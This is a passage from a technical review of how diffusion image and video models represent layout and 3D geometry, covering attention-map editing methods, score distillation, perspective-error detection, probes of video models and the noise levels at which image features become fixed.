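(Real layers first divide each product by √d, where d is the length of the query.) Let the query and key both be (2, 0) for the head, (1.5, 0) for the body, and (0, 2) and (0, 1.5) for the two pieces of wall. The products of the head's query with the four keys are 4, 3, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 1 and 1, which add up to 76.7, so the head gives itself a weight of 54.6/76.7, or 0.712. The full map is:

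| Row | Head | Body | Wall 1 | Wall 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.712 | 0.262 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Body | 0.636 | 0.300 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Wall 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.712 | 0.262 |
| Wall 2 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.636 | 0.300 |

The two cat rows are nearly the same, and so are the two wall rows. Grouping the rows by similarity therefore recovers the cat and the wall without any knowledge of what they are.

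The layer then uses each row's weights to average the values. If the values are 10, 2, 8 and 0, it outputs about 7.7, 7.2, 5.9 and 5.5. The values for the head and body started far apart and are now close together. Copying this map into another picture would therefore tend to make its first two patches look more alike, whatever they show.

### Segmenting photographs with self-attention

Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, used this similarity between rows to outline objects in photographs without any training. Their method, DiffSeg, runs Stable Diffusion v1.4 once on a photograph, with an empty prompt and the time step set to 300 out of 1,000 (t = 0.3). It enlarges the maps from all 16 self-attention layers to 64 × 64 and averages them, giving the finer maps more weight. The distance between two rows p and r is:

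D(p, r) = ½ · Σ_i (p_i − r_i) · ln(p_i / r_i)

In the example, the two cat rows are about 0.02 apart, while a cat row and a wall row are at least 2.4 apart. DiffSeg starts from 256 evenly spaced rows and averages each with every row within a threshold distance (1.1 for everyday photographs). It then merges similar averages in two more rounds and assigns each pixel to the merged map that is strongest there.

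On COCO-Stuff-27, a benchmark with 27 broad categories, DiffSeg reached a mean IoU of 43.6. ReCo, the best earlier method that needed no training on the benchmark's own images, scored 26.3. DiffSeg's lead on Cityscapes street scenes was much smaller, at 21.2 to 19.3. DiffSeg doesn't name its regions, so the scoring matched them to the true ones, which spared it the naming errors that a method like ReCo can make. Its regions also don't always correspond to single objects, and in one example two people form a single region.

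The same algorithm scored 39.1 on COCO-Stuff-27 with attention maps from DINOv1, even though that network used smaller pictures and had less training data. So grouping patches into things isn't unique to generators. Like a probe score, DiffSeg's result doesn't show whether the generator relies on these groups when it makes a picture.

### Prompt-to-Prompt: swapping cross-attention maps

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) changed cross-attention, which links each image position to the words of the prompt. They used Imagen, a Google system that generates a 64 × 64 pixel image and then enlarges it with two more diffusion models. They altered only the 64 × 64 model, because it determines most of the composition.

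To turn a lemon cake into a pumpkin cake, they run the model on both prompts from the same starting noise. At each step, they replace the second run's cross-attention maps with those from the first, in all the layers that have them. The values still come from the new prompt:

layer output = map(lemon cake) · values(pumpkin cake)

The old map determines where each word applies, and the new values determine what it adds there. The swap keeps the same weights and random seed, and it doesn't overwrite the attention between image positions. In the published examples, the pumpkin cake keeps the shape and setting of the lemon cake. Without the swap, the new prompt gives a different composition even from the same noise.

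Swapping the attention maps at every step can constrain the shape too much. When Hertz and colleagues did this while changing "bicycle" to "car", the result was still a bicycle. Stopping the swap partway through let the object take the shape of a car while keeping the composition, which suggests that the early steps matter most for where objects are placed. They show pictures but report no scores, and they acknowledge that the method cannot move an object to another place.

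The attention maps also change during generation. Oh and Park (2026), in *Attention Frequency Modulation*, measured how strongly each position in Stable Diffusion v1.5 concentrates on a few words. In the encoder, this pattern starts as broad areas and becomes more finely divided over the 50 steps. Changing the balance between the broad and fine parts of the maps altered the images substantially, but they do not claim that this separates layout from detail.

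### Plug-and-Play: copying features and self-attention

In *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) left cross-attention unchanged and copied the output of an intermediate decoder layer (its "features") and the decoder's self-attention maps. They chose the layer by comparing activations from 20 pictures of human-like figures, about halfway through denoising in Stable Diffusion v1.4. When they mapped the three main components of the activations to colours, the figure appeared only as a blob in the coarsest decoder layer. In layer 4, legs, torsos and heads each had similar colours across photographs and drawings. Deeper layers mostly held fine detail.

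The method works as follows:

1. Run the deterministic sampler backwards on the source picture to find starting noise that reproduces it.
2. Generate a new picture from that noise with a new prompt, such as one that turns a horse into a robot horse.
3. For the first 40 of 50 steps, replace the features at decoder layer 4 with those from the source.
4. For the first 25 steps, also replace the self-attention maps in all decoder layers.

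The weights and the computations in all the other layers stay the same. Copying features from deeper layers as well preserved more of the structure, but colours from the source, such as the red of a T-shirt, also appeared in the new picture.

Tumanyan and colleagues measured how well the new picture kept the structure of the source. They used a DINO encoder to compute which patches within each picture resemble each other, then compared the patterns for the source and the edit. Lower values mean a closer match.

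| What the method copies | Real pictures from the web | Generated pictures | Artworks and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and self-attention | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Self-attention only | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Features only | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Leaving out either part raises the distance by about half or more, while the match between picture and prompt hardly changes. The toy map suggests why self-attention isn't enough by itself: it specifies which patches belong together, but nothing about what they are. Prompt-to-Prompt preserved structure less well than the full method on generated pictures, even with cross-attention swapped at every step. (The measure favours Plug-and-Play somewhat, because it compares similarities between patches, which is close to what a self-attention map contains.)

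These comparisons omit an important case, which is to start from the source's noise without copying anything. The starting noise clearly matters, because Tumanyan and colleagues report that the method fails if the new picture starts from different noise. To find out why, they generated 100 pictures, one for each combination of ten prompts and ten noise samples. At the first step, the encoder's activations varied much less between prompts than between noise samples. Their explanation is that features copied into the decoder have to fit the activations arriving from the encoder, which depend mainly on the noise. So the copied features and maps need matching noise to impose a layout.

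### Self-guidance: moving and resizing objects

In *self-guidance*, the user specifies a new position or size and the sampler changes the picture until the attention maps agree. Epstein, Jabri and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation*, also worked with Imagen. They compute an object's position as the centre of mass of the cross-attention map for its word:

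centre = Σ (position × attention) / Σ attention

If "burger" has a weight of 0.2 at a horizontal position of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6 at 0.6, its centre is (0.04 + 0.36) / 0.8, or 0.5. To move the burger right by a tenth of the picture's width, the method penalises any distance between this centre and 0.6. It measures size by adding up the weights after suppressing weak ones. Other penalties keep the remaining objects' shapes and every object's appearance close to the original.

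At each guided step, the sampler computes how to change the noisy image to lower the total penalty, and adjusts the noise prediction to match. The terms for position, size and shape use all 36 cross-attention layers. The sampler applies guidance at each of the first 192 of 1,024 steps, then at every second step until the last 32, which are unguided. In examples that Epstein and colleagues say they did not select by hand, a pineapple moves to the right, a punching bag shrinks to half its height and a chicken grows to 2.5 times its size. They report no success rate or other score.

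Unlike Prompt-to-Prompt, the method reads the attention maps without overwriting them. It changes the noisy image instead, as the depth guidance of Kim, Jang and colleagues does. An edit therefore shows that the maps follow an object's position closely enough to guide changes to the layout, but it does not isolate the maps' effect on the picture. Objects that interact can be hard to move separately because their maps overlap. Strong guidance on appearance sometimes copies position too, and Epstein and colleagues suspect that this happens because the architecture gives the network information about position.

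### Editing diffusion transformers

In transformers like Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, words and image patches share one attention layer, so the cross-attention map is only one block of a larger map. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that attention in larger models still falls in the right places but is noisier. Editors therefore have to choose their layers carefully. The paper's method changes the image patches' inputs to attention and works on several versions of both models.

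*AttnRouter* (2026) tests mixing some of the source picture's keys and values into the edited picture's attention at different layers and steps of a 60-block transformer. Mixing in the first or last 15 blocks produced near-copies of the source that matched the new prompt no better than without mixing, or worse. Only mixing in blocks 30 to 45 improved both the match to the prompt and the resemblance to the source. Within these blocks, mixing during the first seven steps raised a combined score from 0.388 to 0.402, while mixing during the next seven raised it only to 0.389.

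The early steps appear to matter most in transformers too, although the effect is small. The experiment does not fully support *AttnRouter*'s claim that blocks 30 to 45 are the part of the network that controls structure, because the comparison leaves out blocks 15 to 30 and the scores measure general resemblance to the source without testing layout separately.

### Which layers settle what the prompt leaves open

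A prompt seldom says exactly where things should go, so the model has to determine most of the layout. Swapping in attention maps from another prompt may not show how it does this. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) directly studied how a model fills in details the prompt leaves open, though they looked at the attributes of people, not layout. They gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label the images, and fitted linear probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. Probes after self-attention layers were more accurate than those after cross-attention layers.

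They then pushed the activations along the probes' directions to make the mix of outcomes more even. The table gives the distance from the target mix, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Where the push is applied | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

Zaleska and colleagues conclude that these decisions are made in self-attention. They suggest that it spreads scattered cues from the starting noise until the whole image is consistent. Some of their other results fit this conclusion less well. When they fine-tuned layers instead of steering activations, cross-attention did better than self-attention on age (0.681 against 0.770) and race (0.449 against 0.524). DiffLens, a rival method that steers units of a sparse autoencoder at the U-Net's bottleneck, got closer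 to the target mix on gender and age.

Their experiment on the larger U-Net SDXL also tested randomly chosen layers, a control that the layout studies lack. For the prompt "a photo of the USA president", they pushed 100 pictures towards Barack Obama. Pushing the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. Some of those pictures might have shown Obama anyway, since the prompt sometimes produces him without a push. Targeted steering also worked in SANA, a diffusion transformer, but the evidence there is a set of example pictures.

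None of this shows where in the model layout is represented, because the probes read an average over all positions, which discards most of the information about where things are. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) connects self-attention with layout and shape, and recommends copying self-attention maps to preserve a picture's structure. This is the same kind of evidence as Plug-and-Play's.

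### Sufficient or necessary

Injecting activations can show that they are *sufficient* to impose a layout under the conditions of the experiment, but not that they are *necessary*, meaning that the model could not form or keep a layout without them. Prompt-to-Prompt transfers a rough layout through cross-attention, while Plug-and-Play transfers a more exact one through features and self-attention, without injecting cross-attention maps. So neither set of activations can be the only one that holds the layout.

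Such overlap is likely because a layout imposed in the early steps soon appears in the noisy image itself, where every layer can use it, including layers that were not changed. A test of whether one component is necessary would remove layout information from it during ordinary generation and check whether objects end up in the wrong places. Plug-and-Play's ablation does not test this, because it removes parts of the copying procedure and leaves the model's own activations intact.

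The architecture also explains some of the success. Because a U-Net's activations form a grid over the picture, copying the left half of the grid mainly affects the left half of the picture, whatever the network has learned. At the extreme, copying the last layer's output at every step would reproduce the source. Preserving a layout is therefore weak evidence of a learned representation, though it is better evidence when the materials, colours and objects change.

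Tumanyan and colleagues compared Plug-and-Play with SDEdit, an older editing method that adds noise to the source picture and denoises it with a new prompt. They included SDEdit as a competitor, but it also serves as a control, because it passes on a spatially arranged version of the source without selecting anything inside the network. With little noise, SDEdit kept the structure but barely changed the appearance. With a lot of noise, it changed the appearance but lost the structure. Plug-and-Play kept structure about as well as SDEdit with little noise, and matched the prompt about as well as SDEdit with a lot. The activations it copies must therefore separate layout from appearance better than the noisy picture does, and their arrangement on a grid would not be enough to explain this.

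For transformers, the nearest equivalent is *FreeFlux* (2025). FLUX supplies position codes inside its attention layers, and *FreeFlux* tested how much each self-attention layer depends on them during generation. Some layers rely mainly on where patches are, and others on how similar their content is. Copying attention in the first kind could transfer a layout largely through the position codes. If copying it in the second kind transferred the layout, that would be better evidence of learned groupings like those of the cat and the wall. But *FreeFlux* uses the distinction to choose layers for different edits, and training shaped both kinds of layer, so its results cannot show how much of a copied layout comes from the architecture.

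## Testing 3D knowledge through distillation, new views and perspective

A depth map describes a scene from one camera position. It can give the distance to a chair's seat and front legs, but not the shape of the sides the camera can't see. A network with 3D knowledge of the chair should also have information about those sides, and all the views should fit one object. Researchers have looked for such knowledge by building 3D objects with the help of an image generator, training a generator to draw new views, checking the perspective in generated pictures, and probing video models.

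### Score distillation

*Score distillation* uses an image generator to guide the construction of a 3D object, without any 3D training data. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, using the 64 × 64 model from Imagen with its weights frozen. The 3D object is a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a small network that takes a point in space and outputs its opacity and colour. To render a picture, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and blends the colours along it. The program can also compute how a small change in the NeRF's weights, θ, would alter the rendered picture, x.

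The NeRF starts with random weights. Each round of optimisation then has five steps:

1. Pick a random camera position, with a light source usually on the same side of the object.
2. Render the picture x from that position.
3. Draw a noise level t and some noise ε, and mix them with the picture as in training: x_t = a·x + s·ε.
4. Give x_t and the prompt to the image model, which predicts the noise ε̂.
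5. Use the difference between ε̂ and ε to adjust θ.

The obvious loss for step 5 is the one that trained the image model, the squared difference between ε̂ and ε. During training, the pictures stay fixed and the model's weights change. Here the model stays fixed and the picture changes. Leaving out constants, the gradient of this loss has three factors:

(ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂x_t · ∂x/∂θ

The middle factor describes how the predicted noise responds to changes in the noisy picture. It is expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise levels, and the full gradient did not produce realistic pictures. Poole and colleagues got much better results by dropping it:

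gradient = E[w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ]

E is the average over noise levels and noise samples, and w(t) sets how much each noise level counts. They prove that this expression, though it looks like a shortcut, is the gradient of another sensible loss. That loss measures how far the noisy versions of the render are from the noisy pictures to which the model assigns high probability.

The formula for the clean estimate shows what the update does to the picture. Since x = (x_t − s·ε)/a and x̂_0 = (x_t − s·ε̂)/a,

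ε̂ − ε = (a/s) · (x − x̂_0)

Stepping against the gradient therefore moves the render towards the model's clean estimate. In the earlier pixel example, the true value was 0.5 and the clean estimate was 0.3, so the update would darken that pixel. The factor ∂x/∂θ converts this darkening into a change in the object, which will also affect how the object looks from other directions.

After 15,000 rounds, or about an hour and a half, the NeRF usually resembles the prompt. To score the shapes alone, Poole and colleagues rendered the objects without colour and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to pick each object's caption from a set. CLIP picked the right one 58.5% of the time. An earlier method, Dream Fields, uses CLIP instead of a diffusion model to guide the optimisation. When they rebuilt it with the same kind of NeRF, it scored 1.4%, close to chance. The recognisable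 shapes therefore can't have come from the NeRF alone.

### Where the consistency comes from

Score distillation is evidence that Imagen has information about how objects look from many views. If Imagen had learned only what peacocks look like from the front, it would pull every side of the peacock towards a front view.

But Imagen receives one render at a time, so it never has to determine whether two renders show the same peacock. They show the same one because the NeRF renders every view from the same points in space. An image model that had learned front, side and back views as unrelated kinds of picture might guide the optimisation equally well. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) notes that the image model and the type of 3D representation can both be replaced in this method.

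Poole and colleagues supply further information about 3D space by hand. They add "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on where the camera is. They start with a blob of density in the middle of the scene, and penalise visible surfaces that face away from the camera. In some rounds they render the object in plain white with shading, because otherwise the optimisation can produce a flat surface with a picture of a squirrel on it instead of a solid squirrel. Even so, whole scenes sometimes ended up painted on one flat surface. They point out that many different 3D worlds produce identical 2D pictures, so no single view can rule out a flat scene.

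In their ablation, the prompt "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat" with no view words produced a flat dog with several faces. Adding view words improved its shape, and then adding lighting and plain white renders made the surface smoother.

### The Janus problem

Researchers call the extra faces the *Janus problem*, after the Roman god with two faces. Pictures of objects show some viewpoints more often than others, and captions seldom mention the viewpoint. *Zero-1-to-3* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows samples from Stable Diffusion v2 and DALL-E 2 for the prompt "a chair", and most of the chairs face forwards. This bias probably comes from the internet pictures that the models learned from.

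The update rule turns this bias into extra faces. Suppose 90% of the training pictures that fit the prompt "a dog" show the dog's face, and the camera is behind the half-finished object. At a high noise level, x_t contains little information about the render, so the clean estimate is close to an average dominated by faces. The update pulls the back of the head towards that average, and updates at lower noise levels can then sharpen the blurred result into a second face. Strong guidance makes this worse by exaggerating features associated with the prompt. Poole and colleagues used a guidance weight of 100, compared with 5 to 30 for ordinary image generation.

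The extra faces show a bias towards certain views, combined with a procedure that judges each view separately. They don't show that the image model has no 3D knowledge. Without view words in the prompt, the model isn't told where the camera is, so even a model with complete knowledge of canine anatomy could treat a front view as a good picture of "a dog" when the camera is behind the object. If a second face still appears when the prompt includes "back view", that is better evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge, though the model may simply have failed to follow the words.

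Besides the bias, Liu and colleagues propose another cause, which is that the model's representations do not explicitly link the same object's appearance from different viewpoints. The two causes are hard to tell apart using score distillation, because either could produce a second face.

Neither team reports how often the problem occurs, and the usual scores may not reveal it. In Poole and colleagues' ablation, the version that produced the many-faced bulldog scored highest on caption matching when CLIP received renders with colour but no shading, probably because a dog with a face on every side is easy to recognise from any direction.

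### Training a generator to draw new views

Liu and colleagues dealt with both causes by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on pairs of views. Their model, Zero-1-to-3, receives a picture of an object and a change of camera position, and draws the object from the new position. For training data, they rendered more than 800,000 artist-made 3D models from the Objaverse collection, each from 12 random positions, which gave about 10 million pictures. As is usual for diffusion models, Zero-1-to-3 learned to predict the noise added to an image, in this case the second view, given the first view and four numbers that describe the camera's movement: the change in vertical angle, the change in distance, and the sine and cosine of the change in horizontal angle.

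The tests used scanned household objects and rendered scenes that each contain 20 random objects. They measured new views with PSNR and 3D shape with IoU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed here on volumes instead of areas. SJC-I builds a NeRF-like object by a form of score distillation, using a diffusion model that takes a picture instead of a text prompt.

| Method | New views, household objects | New views, crowded scenes | 3D shape, household objects | 3D shape, crowded scenes |
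|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 0.505 | 0.220 |
| SJC-I | 6.6 | 8.0 | 0.133 | 0.138 |

The 3D shape scores roughly indicate what fine-tuning adds. Zero-1-to-3 builds 3D objects much as SJC-I does, but with the model fine-tuned on camera pairs. Its IoU on household objects is almost four times as high. The comparison isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues also added penalties for rough depth maps and for disagreement between neighbouring views. Still, most of the knowledge needed to turn an object around was evidently hard to extract before fine-tuning.

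Zero-1-to-3 nevertheless concludes that large diffusion models learn "rich 3D priors" from 2D images alone. Its best evidence is that the model can show objects in impressionist paintings and DALL-E 2 images from new angles, although it was fine-tuned on rendered objects on plain backgrounds. Much of this range presumably comes from its original training. But 10 million rendered views with exact camera positions are a great deal of 3D supervision, and the comparison doesn't include a network of the same design trained only on these views. So the experiment doesn't separate the geometry that Stable Diffusion had already learned from the geometry it learned during fine-tuning.

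It is also unclear where in the network the turning happens. The camera's movement enters through cross-attention, together with a CLIP summary of the input picture. *Fixing the Perspective* (2024) found that this cross-attention effectively reduces to a linear transformation. This is probably because the summary and the camera numbers form a single list, so there is only one "word" to attend to and its weight is always 1. Every image position then receives the same information from that layer. Movement that differs by position, such as a mug's handle shifting left while its far rim shifts right, must be produced by other layers.

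### Shadows and vanishing points

Perspective in finished pictures offers a stricter test than recognisable shapes. In an ideal camera with focal length f, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears at (f·X/Z, f·Y/Z) in the picture, where Z is its distance along the camera's axis. A straight line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (p, q, r) passes through (X₀ + k·p, Y₀ + k·q, Z₀ + k·r). As k grows, its horizontal position in the picture approaches

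f · (X₀ + k·p) / (Z₀ + k·r) → f · p/r

and its vertical position approaches f·q/r. The starting point drops out, so all lines with the same direction head for the same *vanishing point*. (Lines parallel to the picture plane, for which r = 0, stay parallel.) Two kerbs of a straight road must therefore meet at one point, and so must the rows of windows above them. Sunlight imposes a similar rule on shadows, because the lines that join points on objects to their shadows are also parallel in space.

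In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures have the same geometry as photographs. They captioned 400,000 indoor and 125,000 outdoor photographs and used the captions to generate matching pictures. They then trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from photographs, mainly using pictures from the diffusion model Kandinsky 3. One classifier received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only line segments, and the third only a *perspective field*, an estimate of how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and the vertical.

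Generated pictures also have telltale textures, which might affect the line and shadow detectors. To reduce this risk, Sarkar and colleagues trained a fourth classifier on the pixels and kept only the test pictures that it could not classify as real or generated. On these it scored an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The line classifier still reached 0.82 on indoor pictures, and the perspective classifier reached 0.84 on outdoor ones. Without further training, the classifiers also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They failed on pictures from DeepFloyd IF, but a version trained on DeepFloyd's pictures could detect them.

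Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators do not reliably reproduce projective geometry. The scores alone don't prove this, since a classifier can detect a difference that isn't an error. Many of the outdoor photographs came from street-scene collections made for driving research, and photographs taken from cars have a typical camera height. Generated pictures with other camera heights would have different perspective fields even if every line were correct. Camera height is less likely to be the whole explanation because the classifiers also worked when the real photographs were recent ones from social media, and maps of the regions that influenced the classifiers often highlight visible mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lamps. But the maps are selected examples, and the AUC can't be converted into the share of generated pictures that contain an error.

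The study's title ends with "for now", and its generators date from 2023. Later work documents similar faults without repeating the measurement. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings whose parallel edges meet at several different points in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, and in a frame from the video generator Sora. These pictures were chosen for their errors, so they don't give an error rate. *Refracting Reality* (2025) reports that the standard version of FLUX.1-dev draws refraction through transparent objects incorrectly. Objects behind the glass go missing or don't match the rest of the scene. *PICABench* (2025) includes more recent systems, such as Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, but measures the physical realism of edited pictures in general. Current generators may make fewer of these mistakes, so the figures from 2023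 should not be applied to them.

### Probing video models for points in space

Video models have an advantage in learning 3D structure because a moving camera shows the same object from several sides. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small readout could reconstruct scenes from the activations of frozen video models. They ran each generator on noised real videos, much as Zhan and colleagues did with photographs, and took the activations for four frames spaced at least five frames apart.

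The readout is a transformer with four blocks. Each block exchanges information between positions within a frame, then between frames. The readout predicts the depth at each pixel, the camera's movement, and a *point map*, which gives the 3D position of each visible pixel. The point maps for all four frames use the first frame's coordinates, so a table leg that appears in two frames should have the same 3D position in both. Depth maps don't require this consistency. The labels came from VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from pictures. VGGT received every frame of the video, while the readout received features from only four.

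Huang and colleagues added two controls because a readout this powerful could work out some geometry itself. One probes DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, so the readout has to make every connection between frames. The other probes Fast3R, a network trained on 3D data to predict point maps. The table also includes V-JEPA, a video encoder that doesn't generate video, and Aether, a version of CogVideoX fine-tuned on 3D tasks. The objects come from CO3Dv2, a set of videos that each circle a single object, and the scenes come from DL3DV, which contains larger and more cluttered places. The researchers rescaled every scene, so the errors have no physical unit, and they multiplied the point errors by 10. The camera score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

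| Features | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frame by frame | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
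| Wan 2.1, 14 billion weights | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan comes close to Fast3R on objects and beats it on scenes. Fast3R's lead on objects may partly come from its training data, which included CO3D but not DL3DV. A depth score can be a poor measure of 3D knowledge across views. For example, DINOv2's depth error on scenes is almost as low as Fast3R's, but its point error is twice Fast3R's.

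Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between DINOv2 and the video models to the exchange of information between frames. That seems right, but this exchange has little to do with learning to generate. V-JEPA beats CogVideoX on point error and camera movement in both sets of videos. The researchers acknowledge that the models differ in size, training data and training objective, so any of these could explain Wan's lead. Enlarging Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion weights cut the point error by 23% in a smaller test, but the larger version also had more high-quality training data. Enlarging CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion weights made the error 2% worse.

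Halving the width of the readout did not change the order of the methods, though point errors on scenes rose to 1.317 for Wan, 1.551 for Fast3R and 3.344 for DINOv2. Huang and colleagues did not include an untrained video network as a baseline, and any mistakes in VGGT's labels also affect the scores.

The best activations came from the middle layers at a low noise level, though not the lowest one tested. Huang and colleagues call low-noise steps "early" because they count from the clean video. Like Zhan and colleagues, they added noise to an existing scene, so the result doesn't show when geometry forms during generation.

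If a generator is poor at matching the same physical point in two views, that is only weak evidence that it lacks 3D information. Jadon and colleagues found that FLUX.2 Klein was much worse at this than DINOv3. In Huang and colleagues' test, video generators also matched points less accurately than encoders that gave similar or worse reconstructions. DINOv2 matched points especially well, even though its activations were the least useful for reconstructing scenes. Huang and colleagues suspect that the added noise changes each frame's activations differently, which disrupts direct matching more than it disrupts a trained readout.

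In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a readout to predict depth from the frozen activations of DFoT, a video diffusion model that generates frames for given camera positions. They found no meaningful geometry and concluded that training on raw video often fails to produce it. They illustrate this failure with pictures, and a different layer or noise level might have worked better. Their finding is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, whose scores vary widely between models. Some video generators learn 3D structure that a small readout can recover, and others may not.

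### Why good inner geometry can produce faulty pictures

Perspective tests require much more precision than probes. Suppose that one roof line in a picture is horizontal, and another starts 100 pixels above it and slopes down to meet it 1,000 pixels away. If the second line is one degree too shallow, the two meet about 1,210 pixels away. Over the first 200 pixels, the second line is out of place by at most about 3.5 pixels. An error that small would hardly affect an average depth or point error, but a third roof line leading to the original meeting point would reveal it, because the three lines would not all meet at one point.

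A slightly tilted edge also adds little to the training loss, since it affects few positions. Okumura and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares the strength of edges pointing towards each vanishing point in the generated and real pictures. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that more data won't be enough, because correct perspective and shadows require "very tight coordination of detailed information over very long spatial scales". They suggest changing the architecture or adding new losses.

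Recovering geometry from a real video is also an easier task than generating a scene. The camera has already recorded a consistent world, and the network only has to recover it from slightly noisy frames. When a model generates a street from noise, it has to make the left and right halves agree while both are still uncertain. A model could be poor at this even if it does well on real video. Its middle layers could also hold accurate geometry that the later layers only partly use, as the failed interventions on other scene properties suggest.

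Wu and colleagues tested whether better internal geometry improves the output. They fine-tuned DFoT with representation alignment, using VGGT's features as the target, then generated 256-frame videos and measured two kinds of error. *Reprojection error* measures how far points in other frames drift from the positions implied by the scene's geometry. *Revisit error* measures how much the first frame differs from the frame after the camera has turned a full circle.

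| Training | Reprojection error | Revisit error |
|---|---|---|
| DFoT | 0.3575 | 297 |
| With VGGT's geometric features | 0.3337 | 272 |
| With semantic features (REPA) | 0.3337 | 315 |
| With both | 0.3264 | 236 |

Geometric features improved both scores, so the representation seems to affect the output. But the gains were modest, and alignment with semantic features reduced reprojection error by the same amount, so part of the improvement may come from better representations in general. A more direct test would take generated scenes with clear perspective errors and reconstruct their geometry from the activations recorded during generation. If the reconstructed walls were straight and parallel, the error would have arisen in the later layers or the autoencoder. If they were crooked too, the model's internal scene would already have been inconsistent, and the image would have reproduced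 it accurately.

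## Experiments on when layout, identity and detail are fixed

Chen and colleagues could move an object only by changing activations in the first few steps of a run. Several groups have studied this timing directly. They look for the noise level at which an image's layout, the identity of its objects or its fine detail stops being open to change. They have used four main designs:

- *Shared state:* Stop a run at noise level t and finish it several times, with different fresh noise each time. If all the endings have a feature in common, x_t had already determined it.
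- *Prompt switching:* Replace the prompt at noise level t. This measures how long the words can still change a feature.
- *Guidance intervals:* Apply classifier-free guidance only between two noise levels, and see which features depend on where the interval starts and ends.
- *Activation editing:* Change chosen activations during one stage of the run. This measures how long those activations can still change a feature.

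These designs can give different times for when the same feature is fixed. In a hypothetical run with the prompt "a dog on a beach", the dog ends up on the left. Six of ten endings generated from t = 0.9 have the dog on the left, as do all ten from t = 0.8, so the shared-state date is about 0.8. Adding "on the right" to the prompt moves the dog at t = 0.95 but not at 0.9, because the words have only a weak influence on position. Stronger guidance moves it only if applied above t = 0.85. An edit to the activations still moves it at t = 0.7, because the edit is strong enough to erase a half-formed dog and start another. All four results are correct, and in another sense the position was settled at t = 1, because this starting noise always puts the dog on the left with a deterministic sampler and an unchanged prompt.

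### What survives at each noise level

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, used a version of the shared-state design. They added noise to existing pictures and let a trained model restore them with a sampler that adds fresh noise. They describe the noise level by the *signal-to-noise ratio*:

SNR = a² / s²

The table shows what the restored pictures had in common with the originals. The other columns convert the SNR limits into t on four common schedules, the first of which Ho and colleagues used.

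| SNR | Shared with the original | Ho's schedule | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Cosine schedule | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Coarse features, such as overall colour | t above 0.67 | above 0.93 | above 0.94 | above 0.91 |
| 0.01 to 1 | Recognisable content | 0.26 to 0.67 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| Above 1 | Nearly everything | below 0.26 | below 0.35 | below 0.50 | below 0.50 |

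Choi and colleagues call these the coarse, content and clean-up stages. They also compared noisy pictures directly, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Above an SNR of 1, two noisy copies of one face looked much more alike than noisy copies of two different faces, but this difference had almost disappeared below 0.01. The faces came from CelebA-HQ, a dataset in which every face is cropped to a standard position, so this comparison provides little evidence about when an object's position is fixed.

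They then trained models with less weight on the clean-up stage. FID fell from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds. This suggests that standard training spends too much effort on barely visible detail, though it does not test the exact boundaries between the stages. (Physicists have used the same noise-and-denoise procedure, which they call a forward-backward experiment, to look for sharp transitions.)

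### Changing the prompt partway

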